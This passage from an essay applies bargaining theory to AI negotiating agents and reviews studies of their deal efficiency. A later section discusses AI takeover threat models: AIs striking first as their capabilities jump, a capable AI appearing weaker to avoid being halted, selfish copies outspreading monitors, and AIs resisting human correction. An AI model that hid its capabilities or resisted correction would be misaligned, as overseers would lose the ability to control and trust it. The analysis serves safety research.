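When agents bargain only over a price, any deal inside the bargaining range creates the same total value. When they bargain over several issues, they can agree and still miss a deal that both would prefer. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 160 pairs of agents that negotiated job offers or supplier contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues with five options each, giving 3,125 possible packages. Each side had a private table of points, and the researchers could score every package for both sides.

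The pairs of agents reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but only 0.7% of the deals, or one in 154, were efficient. For each of the others, some package would have made one side better off without hurting the other. This test counts near misses as failures, but the average deal also wasted 20.5% of the available value. Both sides wanted the same option on one issue, yet 76.6% of the deals left it out. A package drawn at random from those that both sides would accept is efficient 1.1% of the time and misses the shared option about as often as the agents' deals did. The agents beat random choice on total value by only 3.7 percentage points.

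Researchers tested whether dishonesty caused the wasted value by telling some agents to describe their priorities truthfully and allowing others to misrepresent them. The honest pairs wasted 19.5% of the value and the others wasted 21.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. If dishonesty were the main problem, honesty should have reduced the waste much more.

The agents were bad at working out what their counterparts wanted. They identified the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Li and colleagues then gave a model the same finished transcript and changed only the model's own private point table, which moved its accuracy at identifying the other side's top priority by 15 percentage points. The model was more accurate when its own priorities matched the other side's, so it was partly projecting its preferences onto the other negotiator.

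*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks such as renting a flat or ordering food. The contracts covered terms like lease length and delivery speed as well as price. The five models ran out of time in only 0.6% to 8.2% of tasks, but their deals left 33–43% of the possible joint surplus unclaimed. The best model scored 42.3 out of 100. That score understates efficiency somewhat because it also rewards even splits. A deal that captured the full surplus but gave one side 90% of it could score at most about 49.

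AgenticPay cannot show how much of this waste is strategic. The prompts told agents to keep their preferences secret, which is sometimes sensible. A tenant who admits that the length of the lease doesn't matter can no longer ask for a lower rent in return for accepting a long one. But another result suggests that skill matters. Average scores fell from 36.4 in two-party talks to 30.7 in markets with more buyers or sellers, even though private information should do less harm in larger markets. Agents in those markets had more counterparts to keep track of and could also trade with the wrong one.

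Another approach is to replace one of the agents with a program. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, a test in which the program follows fixed rules and has a hidden price limit, urgency and attitude. The researchers could therefore calculate the best way to bargain with it. All 13 models except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals. Those twelve, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, captured between 52% and 69% of the surplus.

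Zhang and colleagues then tested whether better information would help. They gave the agent either the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits or the traits themselves. For Claude Opus 4.7, the correct probabilities closed only 1% of the gap to the best strategy, while knowing the traits closed all of it. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either, so its problem was using information rather than obtaining it. The result for Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to interpret because even a perfect bargainer does better when it knows the other side's limit. Some of what the model lost to uncertainty may therefore have been unavoidable.

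All 13 models captured slightly less surplus when the counterpart's messages reflected its real attitude than when the messages revealed little. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents conceding too much to a friendly counterpart and coping badly with a pushy one. However, the simulated counterpart does not adapt its rules to exploit the agent, so the test is weak evidence of how two strategic agents would fare against each other.

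### Would harder bargainers fail more often?

In Liang and Xu's game, a worthwhile deal always existed and perfect bargainers would have agreed every time, so high agreement rates do not mean that language models have overcome the strategic problem. The rates also do not mean that agents accept anything, since 12 of the 13 models in TERMS-Bench never made a deal when no price suited both sides.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, used a setting in which even perfect bargainers would miss some worthwhile deals. Agents haggled over products from Craigslist and Amazon, and each knew only its own price limit. For an item listed on Craigslist at $200, the seller's minimum could be anywhere from $60 to $90 and the buyer's maximum anywhere from $40 to $210. If both sides knew these ranges, Myerson and Satterthwaite's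 method implies that even the best procedure without a subsidy would miss every trade in which the buyer's maximum exceeded the seller's minimum by less than about $14. These missed trades make up about 11% of the worthwhile trades but only about 1% of their total value.

In 15,000 negotiations between five models that are now old, each model's average deal rate was between 86% and 98% when a worthwhile deal existed. Most of the models therefore closed a larger share of worthwhile deals than perfect bargainers could have on the Craigslist item. This may be because the agents saw past prices but did not know how the researchers had chosen the price limits, so they had less to exploit. They may also have bluffed less than was profitable. Either way, their deal rates were high partly because they did not push as hard as they could have for better prices.

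Liang and Xu found similar restraint in how agents divided the surplus. At the extremes, all nine models split it more evenly than perfect bargaining would. Impatient buyers got 40% where perfect bargaining would give them 13%, and patient buyers got 71% where it would give them 91%.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest that models may learn to concede too early because developers train them on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Conceding readily also does not guarantee a deal. Among the models that Bergemann and colleagues compared, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and closed the fewest deals. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, then lowered its price quickly. It captured 77% of the surplus and still closed 95.6% of its deals.

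Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models to hold out for better terms by imitating transcripts of a stronger model bargaining with itself. After training, the smaller model's share of the surplus as a seller against GPT-4.1 rose from 32.5% to 60.6%, while its deal rate fell by 9.8 percentage points. It earned more overall even though more trades failed, which is the risk-return trade-off that leads rational states into war.

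After training, the larger model conceded too rarely as a seller, and the share of worthwhile deals it closed fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Neither trained seller averaged more than 68% of the surplus from the deals it closed in any price band. Even at 68%, the larger model would have captured about 34% of the surplus when failed deals are counted as zero, compared with about 38% before training. The additional failures were therefore at least partly due to a lack of skill, because the model would have earned more by conceding more often.

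A second stage of training undid the change. The researchers had each model bargain repeatedly with GPT-4.1 and rewarded it for the share of surplus it won. The larger seller went back to closing 99% of its deals, and its share fell to 40.2%, almost where it had started. The part of the reward that measured the outcome was zero both when an agent walked away and when it accepted a loss-making deal, so an agent could never score better by refusing a bad contract than by signing it. Training an agent to win more for its own side does not necessarily make it hold out for better terms. The results show that training can produce agents that walk away from half of the deals worth making, though they come from only two small models and one training opponent.

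Asking an agent to be tough may have less effect than giving it a better model. In Project Deal, participants who wanted aggressive bargaining were no more likely to sell their items, and did not get significantly better prices after accounting for their higher asking prices. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, people with Opus completed about two more deals, sold the same item for $2.68 more, and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

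The more capable agents won better terms without losing deals. But the participants were colleagues trading spare belongings with $100 each, and Anthropic had not tried to make the market adversarial. The experiment also can't show how many worthwhile trades failed. Most of the 500-plus listed items went unsold, but many may have had no buyer willing to pay what the owner wanted.

A far larger trial suggests that instructions can matter. Liang and Xu report that Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in 2026 with 182,812 negotiations between AI agents, using prompts written by 286 people. The results pointed to prompting strategy and warm language as central influences. Liang and Xu's own agents relied less on language. When they could exchange only numbers, they still agreed 96.4% of the time and captured 92.8% of the surplus before accounting for delay.

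Instructions about patience had a large effect. Liang and Xu told agents to bargain as if delay reduced a deal's value to their principals by more or less than it really did. When the true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned most as sellers, on average, if they bargained as if it were 0.9, which means more patiently. A seller's principal therefore often has a reason to deploy an agent that is more patient than the principal's own situation justifies. The best setting for buyers varied by model. Liang and Xu changed one side's instructions at a time and did not study what happens when both principals choose them strategically. But talks took longest when both agents were patient, at 3.39 rounds, compared with 2.63 when the buyer was very impatient. If both principals exaggerated their patience to win a larger share, their agents could take longer to agree and waste more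 of the value they were dividing.

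## Commitment problems: deals that one side would later break

A commitment problem can stop two agents from making a deal that both prefer to a breakdown in negotiations, because one of them would later gain by breaking the deal. This can happen even if the agents know everything about each other's strength, costs and values, and neither makes mistakes. More information can't solve the problem, since the agent that refuses the deal has correctly predicted what the other would do.

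The simplest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the agents of two companies agree to swap market research. Each can keep the deal by sending real data or break it by sending junk. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps the deal | B breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A breaks the deal | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B sends real data, A gets 3 by cheating and 2 by keeping its word. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating too and 0 by keeping its word. A does better by cheating in either case, and so does B. They both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each. Promising to be honest changes nothing, because an agent that planned to cheat would make the same promise. They need a commitment device, which is anything that binds an agent to a course of action. For example, if a court fined an agent 1.5 for cheating, each agent would do better by sending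 real data, whatever the other did.

Many deals, such as the even split in the $100 game, need no such device. Fearon therefore looked for the circumstances in which states that understood each other perfectly would still break their agreements. He found three: an advantage to striking first, a shift in power over time, and a dispute over something that is itself a source of power.

### The advantage of striking first

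Fearon described two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can trust the other not to. People who deal with each other repeatedly can usually discourage cheating by threatening to retaliate, but that threat doesn't work here because the victim would be dead.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. Whichever side attacks first wins 70% of the time, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.15. Striking first is worth 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, so each side needs at least 0.55 of the prize to leave the other alone. These shares add to 1.1, so no split keeps both sides peaceful.

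Both sides would still prefer an even split, worth 0.5 to each, to the war they end up with. If they attack at the same moment and have even odds, each expects only 0.35. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Against a peaceful opponent, a side gets 0.55 by attacking and 0.5 by staying peaceful. Against an attacker, it gets 0.35 by attacking and 0.15 by waiting.

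In general, let pf be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and ps its chance if it strikes second. A stays peaceful only if its share x is at least pf − cA, and B stays peaceful only if x is at most ps + cB. No deal enforces itself if

pf − ps > cA + cB.

In the example, the temptation to strike first is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is more than the total cost of 0.3. If the first attacker won only 60% of the time, the temptation would fall to 0.2, and neither side would gain by breaking a split that gave each side between 0.45 and 0.55.

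Only one kind of offensive advantage creates this problem. If attacking takes fewer resources than defending but is no more likely to succeed, the range of stable deals narrows but does not disappear. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, war becomes riskier, and states that care most about survival may be more willing to settle.

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages alone have caused many wars. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then, and they began to worry about striking second only late in the crisis. He thought it more likely that such advantages make other problems worse, because they narrow the range of deals that would hold.

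### A rival that is growing stronger

A declining side may attack while it still has good odds. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The rising side could offer generous terms to avoid being attacked while it is weak, but Fearon argues that this can fail because it cannot commit to keeping those terms once it is stronger.

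In his model, the two sides divide a new prize of 1 in every round, forever. They value next round's prize at δ times this round's, where δ is less than 1, so all the prizes together are worth 1/(1 − δ). In each round, A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes every prize from then on. A would win with probability p1 in the first round and with a higher probability, p2, in any later round. A war in any round reduces B's payoff by a one-time amount, cB.

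If B fights at once, it expects (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB. If it waits, A will demand as much as B will tolerate, which is p2 + cB(1 − δ) of each later prize. This leaves B with exactly what it would get by fighting in the second round, (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB. The most A can do to make up for this is to let B have the whole first prize. B therefore attacks immediately if

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB > 1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB].

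Multiplying by 1 − δ and cancelling terms gives Fearon's condition:

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

If δ = 0.9, p1 = 0.3, p2 = 0.7 and cB = 2, the left side is 0.63 − 0.3 = 0.33 and the right side is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so B attacks. All the prizes together are worth 10, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to B. If B waits, A will take 90% of every later prize, and the remaining 10% is worth only 0.9 to B today. Even if B also got the whole first prize, waiting would be worth 1.9.

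A lasting deal would be much better for both. If war also costs A 2, A expects only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 from it. A deal that gave B 60% of every prize would be worth 6 to B and 4 to A. But from the second round on, A could demand 90% and B would give in, so B has no reason to believe that A would keep taking only 40%.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 30% to 70% in eight equal steps, one per round. A can then keep the peace by giving B 95% of the first prize, 90% of the second, and so on down to 60% of the eighth. After that, B gets 10% of each later prize. One round's prize is enough to compensate B for a single step, but not for the whole change at once.

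In this model, B fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, rather than a later attack by A. Fearon gave the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. With control of more of the region's oil, Iraq could have driven a harder bargain, though it was never going to invade the United States. B has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight in the second round rather than accept worse terms, A's growth would bring A no extra bargaining power, and B would have no need to attack in the first round.

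Fearon used Germany's fear of Russia before the First World War to show how hard it can be to make a credible promise. Russia might have liked to promise not to press its growing advantage in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, so Russia would have been tempted to pursue one. This can't explain the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it helps explain why they accepted such a high risk that Russia would not.

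A rising side can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. In the classical balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, which reduced their reasons to attack it.

### Concessions that change the odds

The object in dispute can be a source of strength. Suppose A holds 38% of a territory, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the original value from fighting, so A would rather fight than stay at 38%. B could give A a strip worth 5%. If the resulting split of 43% and 57% lasted, both sides would prefer it to a war.

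But suppose the strip includes a mountain pass that would raise A's chance of winning to 80%. A could then expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% from fighting, so it would no longer settle for less, leaving B at most 36%. B does better by refusing and getting 40% from a war now, provided it cares enough about the long run. So they fight, even though B would have given up the strip if A could have committed to demanding nothing more.

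Fearon's examples were the Golan Heights and a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland. Stalin wanted the islands in 1939, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. The obstacle in such a dispute is that one side doesn't believe the other's demands will end, though to outsiders it can look as if the prize cannot be divided.

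According to Powell, Fearon's later work showed that concessions of this kind need not cause war, even though each one leads to another. If every small piece of land shifts the odds only slightly, A takes the territory piece by piece, and fighting is never better for B than giving up the next piece. War requires a jump in the odds, such as the one the mountain pass causes.

### When is a shift in power too large?

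Powell showed that the same condition lies behind all three cases. Let a be what A can expect by fighting now, a′ what it can expect by fighting in the next round, and b what B can expect by fighting now. V is the value of all the prizes together. A will never accept less than a′ once it is stronger, so the most it can credibly offer B today is everything else, or V − δa′. B fights if b is larger than this, which can be rearranged as

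δa′ − a > V − (a + b).

The left side of the inequality measures the shift in power. The right side is the bargaining surplus, what remains of the total after each party gets as much as it could by fighting. So a deal fails if power shifts in a single round by more than the surplus.

This test is stricter than Fearon's because it predicts war only if B would fight even when A would later settle for the bare minimum. In the example with p1 = 0.3 and p2 = 0.7, fighting is worth 1 to A now and 5 in the next round, and 5 to B now. The shift is 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, which is less than the surplus of 10 − 6 = 4, so peace is possible. Fearon's version led to war because A named the terms in every round and would have kept the whole surplus. If A's chance of winning rose to 80% instead, the shift would be 4.4, and B would attack no matter who named the terms.

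Powell also gave a simple version for sides that are very patient, so that a single round hardly matters to them. If A's chance of winning rises by D and war destroys a share d of the prize, they fight when

D(1 − d) > d.

Suppose d = 0.2. If D = 0.3, the left side is 0.24, so there is war. If D = 0.2, the left side is 0.16, and a deal can hold. The dividing line is D = 0.25. For example, if B now has a 60% chance of winning, B can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the prize from fighting now. After a shift of 0.3, A could get 56% by fighting, which leaves at most 44% for B, less than B expects from fighting now. After a shift of 0.2, A could get 48%, which leaves up to 52% for B.

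When striking first is an advantage, power can also shift without any change in either side's army, because a side that talks instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

Two further problems in Powell's paper are relevant to agents that bargain for someone else. In one, the shift in power happens inside a state. Suppose two states with equal chances of winning a war could split a prize evenly, and war would destroy a fifth of it. One state's leaders have a 40% chance of staying in office if they accept the split, but a 90% chance if they fight and win. They get 90% of their state's share if they stay in office and 10% if they don't. The leaders expect 0.21 of the prize from the split and about 0.33 from war, so they fight, even though their state as a whole expects to do worse. A manager who would lose their job over a settlement has a similar reason to tell the company's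 agent to go to court.

The other problem is the cost of staying armed. Suppose each side holds half the prize but must spend 0.15 per round on defence, which leaves 0.35. If the winner of a war no longer needed to arm, a war with even odds that destroyed a fifth of the prize would be worth 0.4 per round, more than either side gets from peace. President Eisenhower considered this kind of reasoning in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

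### Agents whose strength can jump

States usually gain strength over years, as they build factories, railways and armies. An AI agent might gain it much faster, because its developer can replace it with a better model overnight or run thousands of copies as soon as there are enough chips. If each round of bargaining lasts a month, growth that might be spread over a hundred rounds for a state could happen within a single round for an AI agent.

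In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this reasoning to AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. He gives three reasons why their chance of winning a conflict might rise quickly. Models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. And AI systems increasingly help to improve AI systems, which could make each advance speed up the next. Humans would know that an AI could demand better terms later, so they would have a reason to act against it early. The AI could foresee this and strike first.

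Some of the bargains that humans and AIs might want to make would themselves shift power. If humans let an AI improve itself a little, it would be stronger the next time they negotiated, and if it accepted an off-switch, it would be weaker. As with the mountain pass, neither side can trust the other not to use its new power to ask for more.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, formally models a version of this problem. Humans can halt the development of more capable AI and keep their present terms. If they let it continue, they will have to bargain again with a stronger AI. Suppose, for illustration, that humans now get 6 out of 10. More capable AI would raise the total to 30 but use its greater bargaining power to leave humans only 4. Humans therefore halt development, although both sides would gain from a deal that gave humans 8 and the AI 22.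 Mohseni proves that if the AI could commit in advance to a future split, humans would never halt progress when both sides could gain from it. The problem would also be solved if the AI cared enough about humans not to want to exploit its later advantage.

A commitment device would have to bind a party that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. Its terms would depend on which side had more bargaining power when they agreed on it. Mohseni concludes that such a device is most likely to work if humans and AI set it up while humans still have leverage. Private information complicates the timing. If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a capable AI that is well disposed towards them has a reason to appear weaker than it is.

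One objection to Goldstein's argument is that Powell's condition depends on how much a war would destroy as well as on how fast power shifts. If both sides expected a war to destroy half of everything they wanted (d = 1/2), D would have to be more than 1, which is impossible for a rise in probability. No jump in capability would then make war unavoidable. War could still happen if the AI insisted on keeping the whole benefit of peace, as A does in Fearon's model. An AI that expected to win with little destruction would be more dangerous in this respect than one that expected a long and destructive war.

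Another objection is that an AI might not bargain at all. One reader of Goldstein's online introduction to the paper compared a disaster caused by AI to a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein partly agrees, and limits his argument to AIs in a middle range of capability, because models of bargaining do not apply when one side is as much more powerful than the other as people are than ants. The argument still covers the period in which a deal could make a difference.

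Mohseni discusses Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. If people want only a modest amount of food, land and energy, an AI with limited goals could easily leave them enough. Mohseni accepts this but thinks it fails if the AI's goals could always use more resources, because anything left to humans is then a loss to the AI. People may also want to keep the ability to correct the AI, and that could interfere with its goals more than feeding them would.

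Goldstein mainly proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving themselves. This fits the model, in which B fights over one large jump but accepts the same change when it comes in eight steps. He also suggests giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides would lose more trade by fighting.

### Fear of a rival's AI

States could face the same problem if one of them were about to develop much more powerful AI. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's two main causes of war to this case and considers commitment problems the more important. A government about to gain a decisive advantage might promise not to abuse it, but its rivals would have to rely on that promise after losing the means to enforce it.

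James Fearon doubts that the advantage would be decisive. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that advanced AI will not let a country destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never test such a complex operation in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or deliver its weapons in other ways. If he is right, D is small and d is enormous, so neither side has a good reason for preventive war.

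Karl Mueller replies in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. They may attack because they fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm them, even if it never could. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers with no experience of such technology may dismiss it as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it.

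The risk of war also depends on whether rivals can see what a state is building. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large shifts in power come from deliberate military investment rather than economic growth. If rivals can observe the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters it, and there is peace. If they cannot, a state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result only once it is complete. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence. A data centre is easy to see from above, but it is hard to see what a developer is training inside it, so AI may be closer to the case where rivals cannot observe the investment.

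In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose that the United States could reduce the risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A rival would believe this only if it had some reason to think that the United States would still hold back when it no longer had to.

### Courts, escrow and repeated business

Most AI agents will bargain over goods and services rather than territory, and commerce already has ways of making people keep their word. In the data swap, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma, if each agent pays a deposit of 1.5 to a neutral third party and loses it by cheating, each does better by sending the real data. An escrow service does something similar for a bicycle sale by holding the buyer's $65 until the bicycle arrives.

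Courts can also protect someone whose bargaining position gets worse after a deal. Suppose a supplier can build a machine for $70 that is worth $100 to one customer and only $20 as scrap to anyone else. Once the supplier has built it, the customer can reopen the price. If they split the difference between $20 and $100, the supplier gets $60 and loses $10. A supplier who expects this won't build the machine, and the two sides miss out on a joint gain of $30. Economists call this the hold-up problem. An enforceable contract at $85 solves it because the customer can no longer force the price down.

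Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can keep a deal without a court to enforce it. Suppose two agents swap data every month, and each will stop cooperating for good if the other cheats once. Let δ now be the weight an agent puts on next month's swap, allowing for the chance that there won't be one. An honest agent gets 2 every month, while an agent that cheats gets 3 once and 1 a month after that. Honesty is at least as good as cheating if 2 is at least 3(1 − δ) + δ, so δ must be at least one half. If cheating once brought 10 instead of 3, δ would have to be at least 8/9. Agents that trade regularly can therefore trust each other more safely with small exchanges than with one very large one.

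These methods should cover much of what agents do for identifiable companies, where a court can make the company pay. They work less well when nobody can see the breach. An agent that learns a rival's costs during a negotiation can promise to forget them, but it would be hard to prove in court that the agent had used them later. The methods also work less well for small deals, because suing over a $65 bicycle costs more than the bicycle is worth. Powell noted that binding arbitration can save both sides the cost of a trial, but only if the loser cannot ignore the result or go to court anyway.

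When agents can be copied, the prospect of future business is a less reliable reason to keep a deal. If an agent can cheat and come back under a new name, refusing to deal with it again is no punishment. Its developer may also replace it with a version that doesn't keep its predecessor's promises. In one case of Mohseni's model, honest versions leave 20% of their resources to humans, selfish ones leave nothing, and versions with more resources spread faster. The selfish versions take over if their expected punishment is less than the 20% they save. If monitors catch half of them and take 30% of what they have, the expected punishment is 15%, so they take over. However, an agent with backup copies could survive a betrayal that would destroy an agent without them, and then retaliate.

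All of these methods also depend on an enforcer that both sides have reason to fear. Peter Salib and Goldstein argue that contract and property rights would make repeated trade between humans and AIs possible, but they leave aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them. In Mohseni's model, an AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them keeps them as well off as they were before AI only if the share of its output they can destroy is larger than the share of resources they need. Suppose humans need 10% of all resources and can impose a loss equal to 15% of what the AI produces, so the deal can hold. If the AI triples its output and humans can still do only the same amount of damage, the loss falls to 5% and the deal no longer holds. A law could then protect humans only if another AI or a constraint built into the first one enforced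 it, and people would depend on that enforcer instead.

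## Prizes that cannot be divided

Some prizes, such as a throne or an exclusive licence, are indivisible, meaning that only one side can have them. Fearon accepted indivisibility as a third possible cause of war but found it less convincing than private information and commitment problems. Powell later argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems rather than a separate cause.

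Indivisible prizes seem to be a separate cause of failed deals. Suppose A and B dispute a prize that is worth 1 to whoever holds it. A would win a fight 60% of the time, and fighting would destroy 20% of the prize's value. The fight is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. If they could split the prize, both would prefer any split that gave A between 0.48 and 0.68 to fighting. But if one of them must have all of it, the other gets nothing and would rather fight, so it seems that they have to fight.

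An indivisible prize prevents a deal only if the side that would go without it expects to gain by fighting. In Fearon's model, fighting causes losses separate from the prize, so a side that fights can expect to end up worse off than if it got nothing. If the prize were worth 1, and B had a 10% chance of winning it but would lose 0.2 by fighting whatever the outcome, B would expect −0.1 from a fight and would let A have the prize.

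### Payments, linked issues and turns

Fearon doubted that many issues are indivisible by nature, because the two sides can usually create something in between, for example by having the side that gets the prize pay the other. If the prize in the example is worth $100,000 to each side, A could take it and pay B anything between $32,000 and $52,000, and both would do better than if they fought. Before the age of nationalism, European princes often bought and sold land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

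Two sides with several disputes can settle them together, so that each gets its way on something. They can also take turns with the prize or let chance decide who gets it. Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars among themselves by holding lotteries for construction contracts. *When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2013) reports that the auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's once played rock-paper-scissors for a contract to sell $17.8 million worth of art.

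These solutions can be impractical for governments. The immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War was which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon supposed that nobody thought of having the two candidates alternate, and that this would have broken too many conventions to work anyway. He believed that the obstacle in such cases is usually domestic politics, not the prize itself. For example, nationalism made it politically harder at home for leaders to trade territory, so the negotiators after the First World War were less free to do so than those at the Congress of Vienna a century earlier.

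### The equivalent free lottery

Powell starts from the idea that a fight over an indivisible prize is already a lottery. In the example, A wins the prize 60% of the time and B 40%, and the fight destroys a fifth of its value. The two sides could instead draw lots with the same odds and destroy nothing. Drawing lots is worth 0.6 to A, compared with 0.48 from fighting, and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.32.

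The same reasoning applies however complicated the fight is. If both sides know everything relevant, they can work out each side's chance of ending up with the prize and how much value each would lose by fighting. As long as both would lose some value, both prefer a random draw that has the same odds and avoids those losses. So there is always a deal that both prefer to fighting, even when the prize can't be divided.

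Without a commitment device, neither side can rely on the other's promise to accept the result of the draw. Both know beforehand that the loser will get nothing and can still fight, which is worth 0.48 to A or 0.32 to B. Powell concluded that rational states have two reasons to fight rather than three: private information and commitment problems.

Indivisibility still matters in this account because it makes a deal harder to keep. If A and B could split the prize 60–40, each would get more than it could expect from a fight, so neither would gain by breaking the deal and they would need no court to enforce it. A random draw gives them the same amounts on average but always leaves one of them with nothing, and the loser then has a reason to fight. The fight therefore happens only if the prize cannot be divided and the loser cannot be held to the result.

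This is also why the timing of a payment matters. If A keeps the prize and pays B 40% of what it earns each month, B has a reason to leave A alone and A has a reason to keep paying. If A paid the whole amount at once, B could take the money and then fight for the prize.

### Agents that like risk

Fearon could guarantee a bargaining range only for sides that do not like taking risks. Powell's argument removes that restriction. In the earlier example, two agents each value a share x of $100 at x squared, and a fight is worth 0.3 to each. No split satisfies both, because each needs about $55 to do as well as fighting. But a coin toss for the whole $100 is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to each, so both prefer it to the fight.

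The toss works for any attitude to risk because it offers the same chances of the same results as the fight, without the harm of fighting. Powell credits Fearon with pointing this out to him. But as with an indivisible prize, the loser of the toss would then prefer to fight. The argument does not cover an agent that enjoys fighting for its own sake, since that agent does not see fighting as a harm.

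### What people do with a coin

Kimbrough and colleagues put 180 people in pairs to compete for a prize of 100 by spending money. Both players lost what they spent, whoever won. One player in each pair was stronger, meaning that each unit they spent counted for more. About half of the pairs could toss a fair coin for the prize instead, and if both players chose the toss, they had to accept its result.

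When the stronger player had a 1.5-to-1 advantage, competing was worth 36 to that player and the toss was worth 50, so both players should have chosen the toss. With a 4-to-1 advantage, competing was worth 64, so the stronger player should have refused the toss. Pairs actually competed 40% of the time in the first case and 63% in the second. Having the coin available raised the value left after spending by 69% in the first case and 39% in the second, compared with groups that had no coin. In the 4-to-1 pairs, competing was worth only 4 to the weaker player, so both players would gain from a weighted draw that gave the stronger one between a 64% and a 96% chance of winning.

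A second experiment, reported in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013), let either player reject the result of the toss and compete for the prize instead. The 198 participants stayed in the same pairs for 30 rounds, with a $1 prize in each. Competing was worth 25 cents on average, so a loser who cared only about money in that round should always have rejected the result. But when every pair saw a free toss, losers accepted the result 58% of the time.

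In another version, each player had to pay five cents for the toss. Losers then accepted the result 78% of the time, perhaps because paying showed that a player was willing to cooperate. But few pairs paid, so players avoided conflict in only 20% of rounds, compared with 54% when the toss was free and automatic. These results suggest that people can keep a promise to accept the result without a court to enforce it, at least when they will meet again. A loser could accept in the hope that the other player would do the same next time, but would not have that reason in a single draw for a large prize.

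### Disputed odds and sacred prizes

Powell's argument assumes that the two sides agree on who would probably win. If both are too confident of winning, no lottery for the prize would be acceptable to both. Being able to divide the prize would not help either, because their conflicting estimates would also rule out any split.

A more serious objection is that people may refuse to gamble over something sacred. In Powell's model, the two sides care about who gets the prize and how much they lose, but not about how they decide. A government that tossed a coin for a holy city might disgrace itself. In the example, a draw saves the 0.2 that fighting would destroy. If the two sides together would lose more than that through disgrace, no odds would make both prefer the draw to fighting, and they would need another kind of deal. Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, cites research showing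 that apologies and other symbolic concessions can matter a great deal in such conflicts, even though they have little economic value.

The way people argue for a claim may also make a prize harder to share. Goddard (2006), in *Uncommon Ground*, argues that whether a territory appears indivisible depends on how each side justifies its claim during negotiations. Each side picks the justification that gives it an advantage, but these choices can lock both into positions they cannot reconcile. Hassner, in *The Path to Intractability*, argues that disputes also become more difficult to resolve as they age, because people increasingly see the territory as a single whole with clear boundaries and find it harder to think of a substitute.

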